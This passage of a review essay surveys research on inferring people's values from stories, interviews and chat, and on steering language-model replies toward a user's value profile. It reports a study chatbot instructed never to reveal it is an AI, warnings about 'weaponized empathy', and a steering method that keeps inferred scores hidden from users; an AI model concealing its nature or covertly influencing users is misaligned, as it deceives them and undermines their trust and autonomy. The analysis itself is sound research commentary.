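Ordinary people's stories are harder to encode than fables. For *PersonaBank* (Lukin, Bowden and colleagues, 2017), trained annotators made graphs of 108 stories from personal blogs. In one story, the writer leaves a bowl of water on the deck for a dog, and a squirrel that comes to drink is startled by its own reflection and falls off. The graph links the bowl to the writer's goal of giving the dog water, and that goal to the dog's health. This is fair evidence that the writer cares for the dog. But the writer told the story because the squirrel was funny, and a graph of goals and outcomes has no obvious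 way to represent that.

Only 21 of the 108 graphs include the interpretations, which contain the goals. Lukin and colleagues had one annotator encode each story and did not measure agreement, because they thought people could interpret the stories in too many ways. They also encouraged annotators to skip observations that weren't central to the action. One skipped passage opens a story about a new job, where the writer complains that the restaurant had really messed up the training. Someone looking for values might learn more from that complaint than from the events that follow, because it is the writer's own judgment of those events.

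An earlier attempt at automatic generation used stories closer to conversation. Yoshikawa, Inoue and Higashinaka (2024), in *語り直しを目的とした大規模言語モデルを用いた Story Intention Graphの作成とその評価* ("Creating and evaluating story intention graphs with a large language model for retelling"), collected 67 stories in which crowdworkers imitated the way older people talk. GPT-4 produced a graph that followed the format's rules for 45 of them (67%). The researchers checked only the form of the graphs, but noticed many inappropriate interpretations.

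They also had GPT-4 retell stories using the goals and feelings in its graphs. Of the five retellings they examined, three added suitable information and two added nothing. One narrator kept a diary on picture postcards and suggested using northern scenes in winter and cherry blossoms in spring. The retelling added that the narrator looks forward to the change of seasons, which the original doesn't mention. That may well be true, and the narrator could confirm it after hearing the retelling. An assistant could retell Ruth's Christmas Eve in the same way and let her correct the motives it filled in.

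Neither of these studies turned a graph into a value profile. The most direct test of whether narratives reveal values does without graphs altogether.

### The Nagoya narratives

Zenimoto and Higashinaka published this test in March 2026. They point out that earlier researchers had checked whether programs could find sentences about values in blogs and social media posts, but not whether the programs were right about the person who wrote them. To check that, a researcher needs both a person's narratives and that person's answers to a values questionnaire.

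The researchers recruited 100 native speakers of Japanese, from teenagers to people in their sixties. Each recorded ten unscripted narratives of three to five minutes, speaking as if to a listener, for a total of about 41 minutes per person. Half received the names and definitions of Schwartz's ten values and talked about each in turn. The other half chose their own themes, 322 in all, including freedom, love and family. Afterward, everyone completed the PVQ-RR, a values questionnaire. Hedonism had the highest average centered score (+1.09) and power the lowest (−1.18).

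One speaker in the first group began a narrative on power by calling it very important. On the questionnaire, the same person scored −1.825 for power, their lowest score for any value and well below the already low average. The speaker went on to say that power was important because people who held it had governed the world since ancient times. This largely explains the contradiction, since the speaker was making a point about history rather than expressing a personal ambition. A system that searched for the word "important" would have wrongly concluded that the speaker valued power.

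The excerpt also contains no story, since nothing happens in it and nobody makes a choice. Zenimoto and Higashinaka define a narrative as speaking aloud about one's thoughts or experiences, so their recordings can include short speeches as well as stories like Ruth's. Their results are therefore about what people reveal in monologues, and only partly about stories.

The researchers gave transcripts of all ten of a person's narratives to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download. For each pair of values, the model had to decide whether the person cared more about the first, more about the second, or equally about both.

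Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because 95 of the 100 speakers ranked hedonism above power. A program that always answered "hedonism" would be right 95% of the time without learning anything about individual speakers. Zenimoto and Higashinaka instead used balanced accuracy, which averages the separate accuracies for people who ranked the first value higher, people who ranked the second higher, and people who ranked them equally. A program that always gives the same answer then scores one third. For comparison, they predicted each person's ranking from the average scores of other speakers.

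| Method | Assigned values | Free themes | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other speakers | 0.362 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-14B with the narratives | 0.400 | 0.395 | 0.393 |

The narratives evidently contain some information about individuals that the model could use, but not much. The model was barely better at inferring the values of speakers who talked about the ten values themselves than of those who chose their own themes. This is encouraging for an assistant, which can't ask its users to speak at length about each value, but it also suggests that people reveal little more about a value when they address it directly.

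The results for individual pairs varied widely. The model scored 0.63 on hedonism against power and 0.60 on stimulation against power, but only 0.28 on conformity against tradition and on benevolence against universalism. The values in each of these last two pairs are neighbors on Schwartz's circle, so their definitions overlap and a story about one could easily be about the other.

Some of the variation may be luck, and Zenimoto and Higashinaka report no margins of error. For hedonism against power, two of the three figures in the average come from only five people. If only one of those five had tied scores, the model's answer about that person would change the average by 0.33. Ties are also a problem in themselves, because a single questionnaire answer can decide whether two scores are equal or slightly unequal, and nobody could tell which from a story.

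The baseline is also weak by design. Predicting from averages nearly always gives everyone the same answer for a pair, which balanced accuracy penalizes. An assistant that knew nothing about Ruth could still guess, probably correctly, that she cares more about enjoyment than power. Her narratives would be useful mainly where she differs from most people, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. They plan to give the model information about these general tendencies, try larger models and further training, and use features of the speaker's voice.

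### A stronger model and longer interviews

A larger model might not do much better. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested GPT-5, a far more capable model than Qwen3-14B, on a related task. A chatbot interviewed 46 people for about an hour each, asking ten questions that invited concrete stories, plus three to five follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as conflicts between two of Schwartz's values, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

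| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 0.392 |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the interview | 0.388 |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |

An hour of conversation made no measurable difference, and the margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Su and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause. In 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing in the interview that favored the person's actual answer over the alternatives. In a separate check, the model looked for evidence without seeing anyone's answers. It found relevant evidence for about half of the person-question pairs, but this evidence favored the person's own choice only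 35% of the time. In the same cases, the most common answer was right 48% of the time.

From Ruth's story about Christmas Eve, for example, an assistant could reasonably conclude that she puts her family before money. But if her brother asked to borrow savings she had promised to a friend, she would have to choose between two people close to her, and the assistant couldn't tell from the story which she would choose. Even a model stronger than GPT-5 couldn't tell from the interview if it doesn't contain the evidence.

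These results don't contradict the Nagoya study, because decisions depend on more than values and are therefore harder to predict than questionnaire scores. The interviews also contained more general information about the participants. Adding the follow-up questions raised GPT-5's success at guessing their type on a popular personality test from 33% to 54%, though Su and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence.

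Researchers have had more success with personality traits, which describe how people tend to behave rather than what they consider important. Wigler and colleagues cite a study of 1,409 people in which a trained model's estimates from spoken life narratives correlated with questionnaire scores at about 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 518 people about their experiences. GPT-5 mini's estimates were weak and inconsistent when they prompted it without further training. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on most of the interviews and the matching questionnaire scores. In the better of two runs, its estimates for the remaining people reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

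Training on labeled narratives may therefore matter more than using a stronger model, which makes the Nagoya recordings valuable even though 100 speakers is a small number for training. However, Zhu and colleagues combined interviews with firefighters, first-year students, people with multiple sclerosis and other groups, and the groups answered different questions. A trained model might do well partly by recognizing the group and predicting its average, which would be less useful for telling one firefighter from another.

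Wigler and colleagues report a still higher figure, but for stories written by a language model. The model wrote life stories to fit the personality profiles of 290 real people, and a second model recovered the original scores with an average correlation of 0.75. The researchers caution that this is not comparable with results from human narratives. The model was given the whole profile for each story, whereas Ruth may talk about her children every day and never mention that she wants to start a business.

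### Reasons that people invent

The fox's excuse illustrates that people don't always know why they did something, which is a general problem for learning values from stories. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely believe a reason they have made up.

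Ruth may likewise have refused the Christmas shift because she was tired, and settled on the decorations as her reason later. Su and colleagues suspect something similar in their interviews, arguing that when people do say how they would handle a particular kind of trade-off, they are often rationalizing after the fact.

An invented reason can still be informative. To satisfy herself, Ruth has to choose a reason she considers good, and she cited her children rather than her own fatigue. An assistant can use that to advise her by standards she would endorse, but it should be more careful about predicting what she will do the next time someone offers her double pay. A reason may also reflect what the teller thinks other people will respect. The ant, for example, might cite justice because it sounds better than greed.

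This objection also applies to questionnaires. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* notes that they depend heavily on people's insight into themselves and are open to biased answers. If Ruth has persuaded herself that she lives for her family, both her stories and her answers on the PVQ-RR will reflect that belief. A system could then agree closely with her questionnaire and still be wrong about her values.

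As a precaution, a system can give more weight to what people did than to why they say they did it, and look for the same choice in several stories. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behavior in situations that closely resemble the decision at hand, but they have not shown that this works. When they asked 26 participants four fixed questions of roughly this kind, for example about a rule and a time they broke it, GPT-5's predictions did not improve.

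### Stories that suit the listener

People also choose their stories to suit their audience. The sociologist Erving Goffman described social life as a series of performances in which people present a different front to different audiences. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) examined whether the values people express also vary by audience. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs with friends, relatives, colleagues and others, and a language model rated each conversation on Schwartz's ten values. The data are chats rather than stories, but people choose what to say in both.

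A program given only these ratings matched conversations to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing. For someone with four relationships, it would be right about 40% of the time instead of 25%. Before seeing any results, the participants had also written down how they thought they differed between relationships, and their descriptions matched the system's findings more often than chance would explain (odds ratio 1.78). Part of the difference between relationships probably comes from subject matter, since people discuss deadlines with colleagues and illnesses with their parents. Koo and colleagues accept this because they consider the topics people discuss to be part of the relationship.

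They don't treat any of these profiles as the authentic one. This seems right, and it suggests that an assistant should record whom a story was for. If Ruth asks for help with a job application, she may describe the month she beat every sales target. She picked that story for an employer, so an assistant that took it as a general guide to her values would overrate achievement when she next asked how to spend her evenings.

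The assistant is an audience too. The Nagoya speakers knew that researchers would collect their recordings, and the people in Su's study typed their stories to a chatbot. Ruth might leave out the vending machine if she thought the assistant would find it unkind, or exaggerate her devotion to her children because the assistant had praised that devotion before.

### People who don't see life as a story

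The philosopher Galen Strawson objects to the idea that everyone experiences life as a narrative. In "Against Narrativity" (2004), he calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of themselves as having been there in the distant past and as continuing into the future, and Episodic if they don't. He says he is Episodic and denies that this makes a person's life worse. He also argues that people who keep retelling their past tend to smooth and improve it, and may therefore understand themselves less well.

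This objection is aimed at theories like McAdams's, and it would be serious for an assistant that began by asking users to describe their lives as a series of chapters. A system that learns from anecdotes needs only individual stories. Ruth could tell the story of Christmas Eve without connecting it to the rest of her life or thinking of herself as a heroine, and so could an Episodic person.

Some people tell few anecdotes, or tell them without motives or judgments. Even when Su and colleagues asked for particular kinds of experience, six of the 26 participants had nothing informative to offer for one of the four questions, usually because no such experience came to mind. A system that relies on stories will have less information about such people, and it may not detect the gap. In pilot tests by Koo and colleagues, models gave low ratings to values that people had not discussed. Koo and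 colleagues solved this by adding a "no data" option.

Suppose Ruth's brother uses the same assistant and describes his Christmas by listing who came and what they ate. The assistant shouldn't conclude from this that he doesn't care about tradition. It should leave most of his profile blank. If it needs to know what matters to him, it could ask him directly or give him a questionnaire, which he may find easier to answer than a request for a story.

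## How accurately can values be inferred from ordinary chat?

People mostly send assistants everyday requests and remarks, not interview answers or stories. In a single week Ruth might ask for a soup recipe, get help with an email to her landlord and complain about her manager. Studies of whether a system can learn someone's values from such messages report accuracy on three different tasks. Suppose Ruth writes, "I'm not missing my mother's birthday for a shift."

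| Task | Question about Ruth | What researchers compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a value in text | Which value does this sentence express? | The judgments of people who read it |
| Predicting a value profile | How would she fill in a values questionnaire? | Her own questionnaire |
| Predicting a response | What will she say or choose in a new situation? | What she says or chooses |

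A system can succeed at one task and fail at another. It might correctly detect benevolence in the sentence about the birthday but overrate it in Ruth's profile, since nearly everyone says such things about their mother. Or it might get her profile right but wrongly predict that she will refuse a shift on her cousin's birthday.

### Detecting values in text

For *VALUENET*, an early dataset for dialogue systems, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) searched a collection of everyday social situations for keywords linked to Schwartz's ten values and assembled 21,374 short descriptions. Four crowdworkers judged whether each description fitted a given value, went against it or was unrelated to it. They agreed 64.9% of the time, and the researchers kept only descriptions that at least three workers labeled the same way. Even on these easier cases, the language models they trained matched the labels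 only 55% to 67% of the time. The highest-scoring model recognized almost none of the situations that went against a value.

Discarding the disputed cases assumes that each sentence has a correct label. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) instead studied the disagreements in *Whose Values?*. After some training, 1,079 Americans each rated how strongly 30 posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility, which some saw in the post's reminder not to judge strangers too quickly.

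On average, two people's ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of 0.20. People agreed more than this figure suggests, because two people who each find a single, different value in a post have a slightly negative correlation even though they agree that 17 other values are absent. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was lower still, at 0.165. After Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the posts that people agreed about most, its correlation with individual raters rose to 0.29. The correlation reached 0.33 when they also adjusted the predictions for each rater, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions.

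That adjustment helps predict which values a particular reader will see in a post, but not which values its writer holds. Readers may also project their own values onto what they read. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value predicted how strongly they saw it in posts. If Ruth mentions that her rent has gone up, a reader who values security might see a concern for security, while another might see small talk. A detector trained on such judgments learns to predict which values a group of readers tends to see.

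Language models also make mistakes of their own, often by confusing related values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The models' first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among their first three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right on its first choice. In about half the errors, the model chose a neighbor of the right value on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected by chance.

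The models confused some pairs of values mainly in one direction. They mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%. If Ruth complained that the town gives free school lunches to some poor children and not others, a model might conclude that she was expressing kindness when she was concerned about fairness. Over many messages, this kind of error would steadily raise the benevolence score and lower the universalism score, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. The models received only the names of the values, without definitions, which may explain some of the confusion.

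Values are probably harder to infer from ordinary messages than from these texts. Chetvergov and colleagues started with tens of thousands of candidate texts that two models had labeled independently. The models agreed on only about a third, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring texts from that third. One of the models could also label a text as expressing no value, and it did so for 12% to 31% of the candidates, depending on which value the other model had chosen.

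In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used real messages from a week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. To respect users' privacy, they had a model list only the values that users stated explicitly. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says that they want everyone to come and the reunion to strengthen family bonds. The model would list "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even though the user had alluded to the difference in cost.

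The rule prevents many false inferences but leaves little data on users' values. The model found no user value in 54.9% of 308,210 conversations, even after Huang and colleagues had removed the 56% of their original sample that was largely factual. The most common user values were authenticity (3.8% of conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). Many of these were probably wishes about a piece of writing. Someone who asks for a clearer email may not care about clarity in the rest of life.

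Even a value that a system detects correctly may not be the user's own. Ruth might paste in a job advertisement that praises ambition, or repeat her manager's opinion of people who leave at five. She might also be making a general point, like the Nagoya speaker who called power important. To infer a person's values from their sentences, a system has to decide whose value each sentence expresses, how strongly that person holds it, and how it ranks against values that never came up.

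### A month of chat with Day

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a system could infer people's values from casual conversation. They recruited 20 people in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities among them, through personal and professional contacts. Each participant chatted with Day, a Claude Sonnet 4 chatbot instructed to act as a good friend and never identify itself as an AI. Participants had to complete at least eight five-minute sessions, but they talked to Day for an average of 3.3 hours and sent about 159 messages over 24 days, on subjects from rodeos and video games to burnout.

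Day's basic instructions did not mention values, but before each session a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier conversations and planned the next one. One of its two planning prompts asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The conversations were therefore casual but more probing than Ruth's requests for recipes, and they probably revealed more.

Participants also completed the PVQ-RR. Gemini then answered the same 57 items as if it were the participant, using only the chats. For each item it gave a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and its reasons. Its score matched the participant's 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. For whole values, Gemini's scores and the participants' had a rank correlation of about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues describe as moderate.

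### Would guessing the average have done as well?

These figures may overstate how well the system infers values from chat. Suppose 17 of 20 participants gave 4, 5 or 6 to an item about making their own decisions. A program that always answered 5 would come within one point for 85% of the participants without reading any messages.

Yun and colleagues don't report how well such a program would have done, but they do report a statistic that helps, called quadratic weighted kappa:

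κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and expected disagreement is the same average when each person's rating is paired with a prediction at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If a program gives everybody the same rating, random pairing doesn't change the disagreement, so its kappa is 0 even if its predictions are often close.

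| Value | Exact matches | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction: thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Power: resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security: societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Average of all 19 values | 30.1% | 63.6% | 0.25 |

The model's estimates of how much participants valued independent thought were close three times in four, but they barely distinguished those who cared more about it from those who cared less. Most participants presumably said that forming their own opinions mattered to them, so a high estimate was likely to be close. The estimates for humility were close less often, but they distinguished participants better than the estimates for any other value.

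An average kappa of 0.25 suggests that the chats contained some information about individuals, but even this score may overstate the model's accuracy. Each value has three items, and some items are more popular than others. For example, fewer people would probably admit to wanting expensive things that show their wealth than to wanting the power that money can bring. A program that used only the items' popularity would score above 0 without any information about the person.

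The rank correlation of 0.58 is also hard to interpret because people's priorities resemble one another, as the Nagoya speakers' low scores for power showed. The published results therefore don't establish whether the inferred profiles were closer to people's own answers than the population average would have been. A model with a positive kappa can still be further from those answers than the population average is, if it detects real differences between people but exaggerates them.

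### How the inferences went wrong

Yun and colleagues then interviewed the participants and showed them the model's reasoning for every item, which makes the causes of some errors visible.

The model sometimes rated a value as unimportant to a participant because he had never mentioned it. One PhD student rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave him 2, writing in his voice that it was "not really something I think about", when he had just never discussed the subject with Day. On the same item, the model gave another participant a 5, matching his own answer, although he had never discussed national security either. It inferred this from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school.

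The model also read too much into small details. Another PhD student told Day about a cheap kebab he had for lunch, and the model cited it as evidence that he did not care about being wealthy. It rated him 2, while he had rated himself 5. Students eat cheap lunches whatever they think of money, so the kebab was almost no evidence of his values. The model had trouble with wealth in general, and its answers to the three items about it were inconsistent, apparently because it distinguished between having money, having the power that money brings, and showing it off. Participants mostly treated the three as belonging together.

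In other cases the model picked up something real but attached it to the wrong value. A shy participant had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting never to be shamed, with 95% confidence. She gave herself 3, explaining that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The item measures face, or concern for public image, but the model had treated a private feeling of shame as evidence of it. The model also gave a 5 for wanting power over people to a participant who enjoyed "psychoanalyzing" the chatbot. He gave himself a 2 and said he was just curious.

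The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, which Yun and colleagues suspect it learned from its training data. The models Chetvergov and colleagues tested showed a similar tendency, choosing security, conformity or tradition for 26.9% of the texts when the correct figure was 29.9%. If this tendency is general, assistants will judge their users to be more independent and less traditional than they are.

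Participants sometimes accepted these mistakes. After reading the model's explanation for rating him indifferent to his country's security, the PhD student said, "Wait, this one is really true." He had answered 5 on the questionnaire, and the only new evidence was a well-written explanation based on a topic not coming up in the chat. Yun and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses apparent understanding to influence people.

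As with the Osaka android, a user's agreement is weak evidence that the inferred values are accurate, so a blind comparison is a better test. Before seeing any explanations, participants compared a chart of their questionnaire scores with a chart of the inferred scores, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose the questionnaire chart and five (25%) chose the inferred one. If participants had seen no difference, they would have split about evenly, so most seem to have recognized something in their own answers that the model had missed.

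### Imitating a person

The third task is to predict what somebody will say or do. For this task, Yun and colleagues had a model answer five questions as if it were the participant. Two were the same for everyone, including whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or individual freedom. The other three were questions that participants had said they would ask a potential friend. Participants then rated four unlabeled answers to each question from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

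| What the model had to go on | Rating for personal questions (1–6) | Overall rating, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| The person's chats with Day | 4.83 | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random values | 3.70 | 51% |
| Instructions to be the person's opposite | 2.27 | 35% |

The percentages rescale the average rating so that 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100%. A score of 77% therefore means an average rating of about 4.85 out of 6, not that the model gave the right answer 77% of the time.

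Both the chats and the questionnaire clearly did better than random values. The chats did better than the questionnaire by only about a fifth of a point, and the questionnaire did slightly better on the question about wealth. The questionnaire's nineteen numbers were therefore nearly as useful as a month of conversation for producing answers that people accepted as their own.

The ratings reflect both what an answer said and how it sounded. The chat-based model could borrow people's phrases and mention things they had told Day about, such as national parks and a fear of heights, which made its answers feel personal. One participant said that an answer was exactly what he believed, but that he would never say it that way. Others may have rated an answer highly because it sounded like them, even if they only partly held the opinion.

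Participants also judged the answers without first writing their own. The Barnum effect probably helps explain why the model with random values scored 51%. Some participants gave high marks to both the answer written for them and the one written for their opposite, because each expressed something they believed. The study did not include a model with average values, which would have been harder to beat than one with random values.

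### Predicting survey answers

Other researchers have avoided these problems by using the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political, religious and moral attitudes. They predict answers a person has already given from that person's other answers instead of from chat. This task is easier in one respect, because the model gets direct statements of what people think and doesn't have to interpret casual remarks.

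In *ValueSim*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 232 of a person's answers and had them predict the person's other answers. A model first turns the answers into a life story. It then uses the story to make three separate predictions, one based on the person's beliefs, one on their emotions and one on their habits, and a final prompt has it weigh these against one another. In a test on 100 people, the best version was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 43.7% when the same model received the list of answers without a story, and 19.4% for random guessing. Giving the model more answers improved accuracy, but the gains shrank after about 100.

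Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, also compared their models with always guessing the most common answer. For each of 800 people, they gave the models 200 statements based on that person's survey answers, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and asked which of several new statements the person would choose. In one version, the models had to predict only the broad answer, such as whether the person feels secure, and in the other, the exact answer, such as "very secure" or "quite secure".

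| Method | Broad answer (% correct) | Exact answer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o with no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o with demographic information only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
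| A small model trained on other people's answers | 73.3 | 59.9 |

None of the ten models that Jiang and colleagues tested without further training predicted people's broad answers better than a rule that gave everyone the most common answer. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came within half a point of the rule. GPT-4o did worse than the rule even when given 200 statements about each person, and it predicted exact answers better from demographic information alone than from those statements.

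The statements did contain useful information about individuals. A simple method that found the people whose answers were most similar to a given person's and copied their majority answer was right 73.7% of the time. So the language models had the evidence but used it poorly. In the hour-long interviews described in the previous section, Su and colleagues found that the evidence was usually missing. An assistant that has only Ruth's chats might both lack evidence and make poor use of what it has.

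These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The comparison still matters because GPT-5, working from those interviews, also did slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer. The trained model's success suggests that a system could do better by starting from what people similar to Ruth usually say and changing its estimate only where she gives it a reason to. It would need data from many other people, and at first it would describe Ruth as a typical member of whatever group she resembled.

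### When the questionnaire and the chat disagree

All the figures for value profiles are calculated as if the questionnaire answers were correct, but questionnaires have errors too. Some of the five participants who preferred the inferred chart could explain what had gone wrong with their questionnaire answers. One had misread items about leadership. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose middle answers, and that she would be more opinionated if she did it again. The wording also made one participant hesitate over whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable", because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

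Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, argue that questionnaires are the wrong standard for something as complex as values. They asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and to complete an older questionnaire by Schwartz. A program then grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 themes, such as faith, empathy, honesty and work, and counted how many words in each essay belonged to each theme.

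The themes matched the questionnaire in sensible ways. For instance, people who wrote about religion tended to score high on tradition and low on self-direction. But the links were much weaker than one would expect between two measures of the same thing. Many explained only a few percent of the variation in people's scores, and several themes, including work, had no notable link to any of Schwartz's values.

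Boyd and colleagues illustrate the gap between essays and questionnaire scores with one participant, who wrote about trying to treat everyone morally, work hard, make money honestly and stay positive. The questionnaire put self-direction (+0.88) and hedonism (+0.61) at the top and power (−1.72) at the bottom, and honesty and hard work did not appear in the results. In the researchers' view, the essay shows a coherent set of guiding ideas that is not evident from the scores.

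That comparison is a little unfair to the questionnaire. A score of −1.72 is a strong result, and it fits an essay that never mentions influence or status. The two methods also measure different things. The essay shows what comes to mind when someone describes their values, while the questionnaire shows how they rank a fixed list that includes things they would never have thought to mention. Counting words is also a crude way to read an essay, since someone who writes that they have no time for religion still uses a religious word. Some of the weak links may therefore reflect the program's limits, and a current language model would read the essays better.

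Behavior could help decide whether text or a questionnaire is the better measure of values. Boyd and colleagues also asked people to write about everything they had done in the past week, and they report that free text predicted this behavior better than the questionnaire did. This is the best argument for trusting text, but the measure of behavior also came from people's writing. A parent who writes mostly about her children in one essay is likely to do so in the other, partly because she values them and partly because she tends to write about them.

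Consistent answers don't show that a model has inferred someone's values accurately. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the model's answers to the three items for each value agreed with one another slightly more than people's did (a median reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.72). But a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong if it applies one mistaken impression of a person to all three items. Having people repeat the questionnaire after two weeks, as HugAgent did with its questions, would be more informative, because it would set a realistic limit on how accurate a system can be.

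Sometimes both measures may be right. One participant gave herself 5 out of 6 for caring about nature, and the model gave her 2. On reflection, she said she did care a lot but wasn't doing much about it. Her own score is the better guide to what she would want an assistant to take into account, while the model's might better predict whether she will join a beach cleanup. A developer has to decide whether the profile is meant to guide the assistant or predict behavior before calling either score an error.

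Suppose Ruth ranks tradition near the bottom on a values questionnaire but asks her assistant for feast-day recipes all year. She may cook them to please her mother, in which case the ranking is right and the recipes are evidence of benevolence. Or she may have ranked tradition low because she read "traditional values" as a political slogan, in which case the recipes are the better evidence. More recipe requests would not help the assistant decide between these explanations, but asking her whom she cooks for might.

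## How does a system use a value profile, and do its answers improve?

Even an assistant with an accurate value profile of its user has to turn 19 scores into a reply, and most of the values will be irrelevant to any given question. Paul, who agreed readily with everything on the values questionnaire, works in his father's hardware store. He tells the assistant that his father will retire next year and expects him to take over, but that he would rather leave and make furniture. He asks how he should think about it.

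Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built and tested a method for questions like this. They want the reply to express the user's own priorities and don't try to predict what the user will choose.

### Picking the relevant values

A language model first reads Paul's message and rates how relevant each value is to it: 1 if the value is central, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant. The system then multiplies this rating, *r*, by Paul's centered score for the value, *u*:

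*s* = *u* × *r*

The table works through six of Paul's values. His average answer on the questionnaire is 5.11, so a value for which he answered 6 all three times scores +0.89.

| Value | Paul's score (*u*) | Relevance (*r*) | Product (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction: action | +0.56 | 1 | +0.56 |
| Benevolence: caring | +0.89 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Benevolence: dependability | +0.23 | 1 | +0.23 |
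| Universalism: nature | +0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Security: personal | −0.44 | 1 | −0.44 |
| Tradition | −0.77 | 1 | −0.77 |

The system steers the reply toward the two values with the highest products, here self-direction and caring. It also gives less weight to up to two relevant values with negative scores, here tradition and personal security. Nature matters as much to Paul as caring does, but the system ignores it because it isn't relevant to the store. If Paul had asked how to cut a dovetail joint, every relevance rating would be 0 and the system would not adjust the reply.

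Small differences in the scores can change which values the system picks. If Paul had answered 6, 5 and 5 for caring rather than 6, 6 and 6, the system would have picked dependability instead, and the reply might have focused on the people who rely on him at the store. Profiles inferred from chat often contain larger errors than that.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited steering to two values mainly for technical reasons. They used small models, and steering them toward more than two values at once tended to weaken each effect and make the replies less coherent. They also acknowledge that the relevance ratings are the same for every user, although one son might see leaving a family business as a matter of tradition and another as a matter of money.

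### Three ways to steer a reply

The simplest way to steer the model is to add instructions to its prompt. The instructions name and define the two chosen values, and tell the model to put them ahead of the lower-priority ones but not to name the values in its reply. Paul would therefore read advice that favored his independence without learning that the assistant had a score for it, which would make a wrong score hard for him to notice.

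Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the model on pairs of short replies, one expressing a value and the other not, and calculated the typical direction in which the activations differed. While the model writes a reply, the system adds this direction, as a vector *v*, to the activations *h* in some of the middle and later layers:

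*h* → *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. For Paul, the system would add one vector for self-direction and another for caring.

The third way uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each of the 19 values on roughly 137 pairs of replies, using direct preference optimization, which makes the reply that expresses the value more likely and the other reply less likely. In the main tests, they combined both activation steering and adapters with the prompt.

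### How well the replies matched the profiles

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write dilemmas in which two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle conflict. They kept 1,501 after filtering and used most of them for training. They tested the final system on 132 others, pairing each with 152 value profiles. They chose these profiles to be as different from one another as possible, drawing them from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who had filled in the 57-item questionnaire.

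They compared the method with three baselines. In the first, the model received no information about the user. In the second, it received the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. In the third, it received the whole profile, with each of the 19 values sorted into one of five bands from "strongly prioritize" to "much lower priority".

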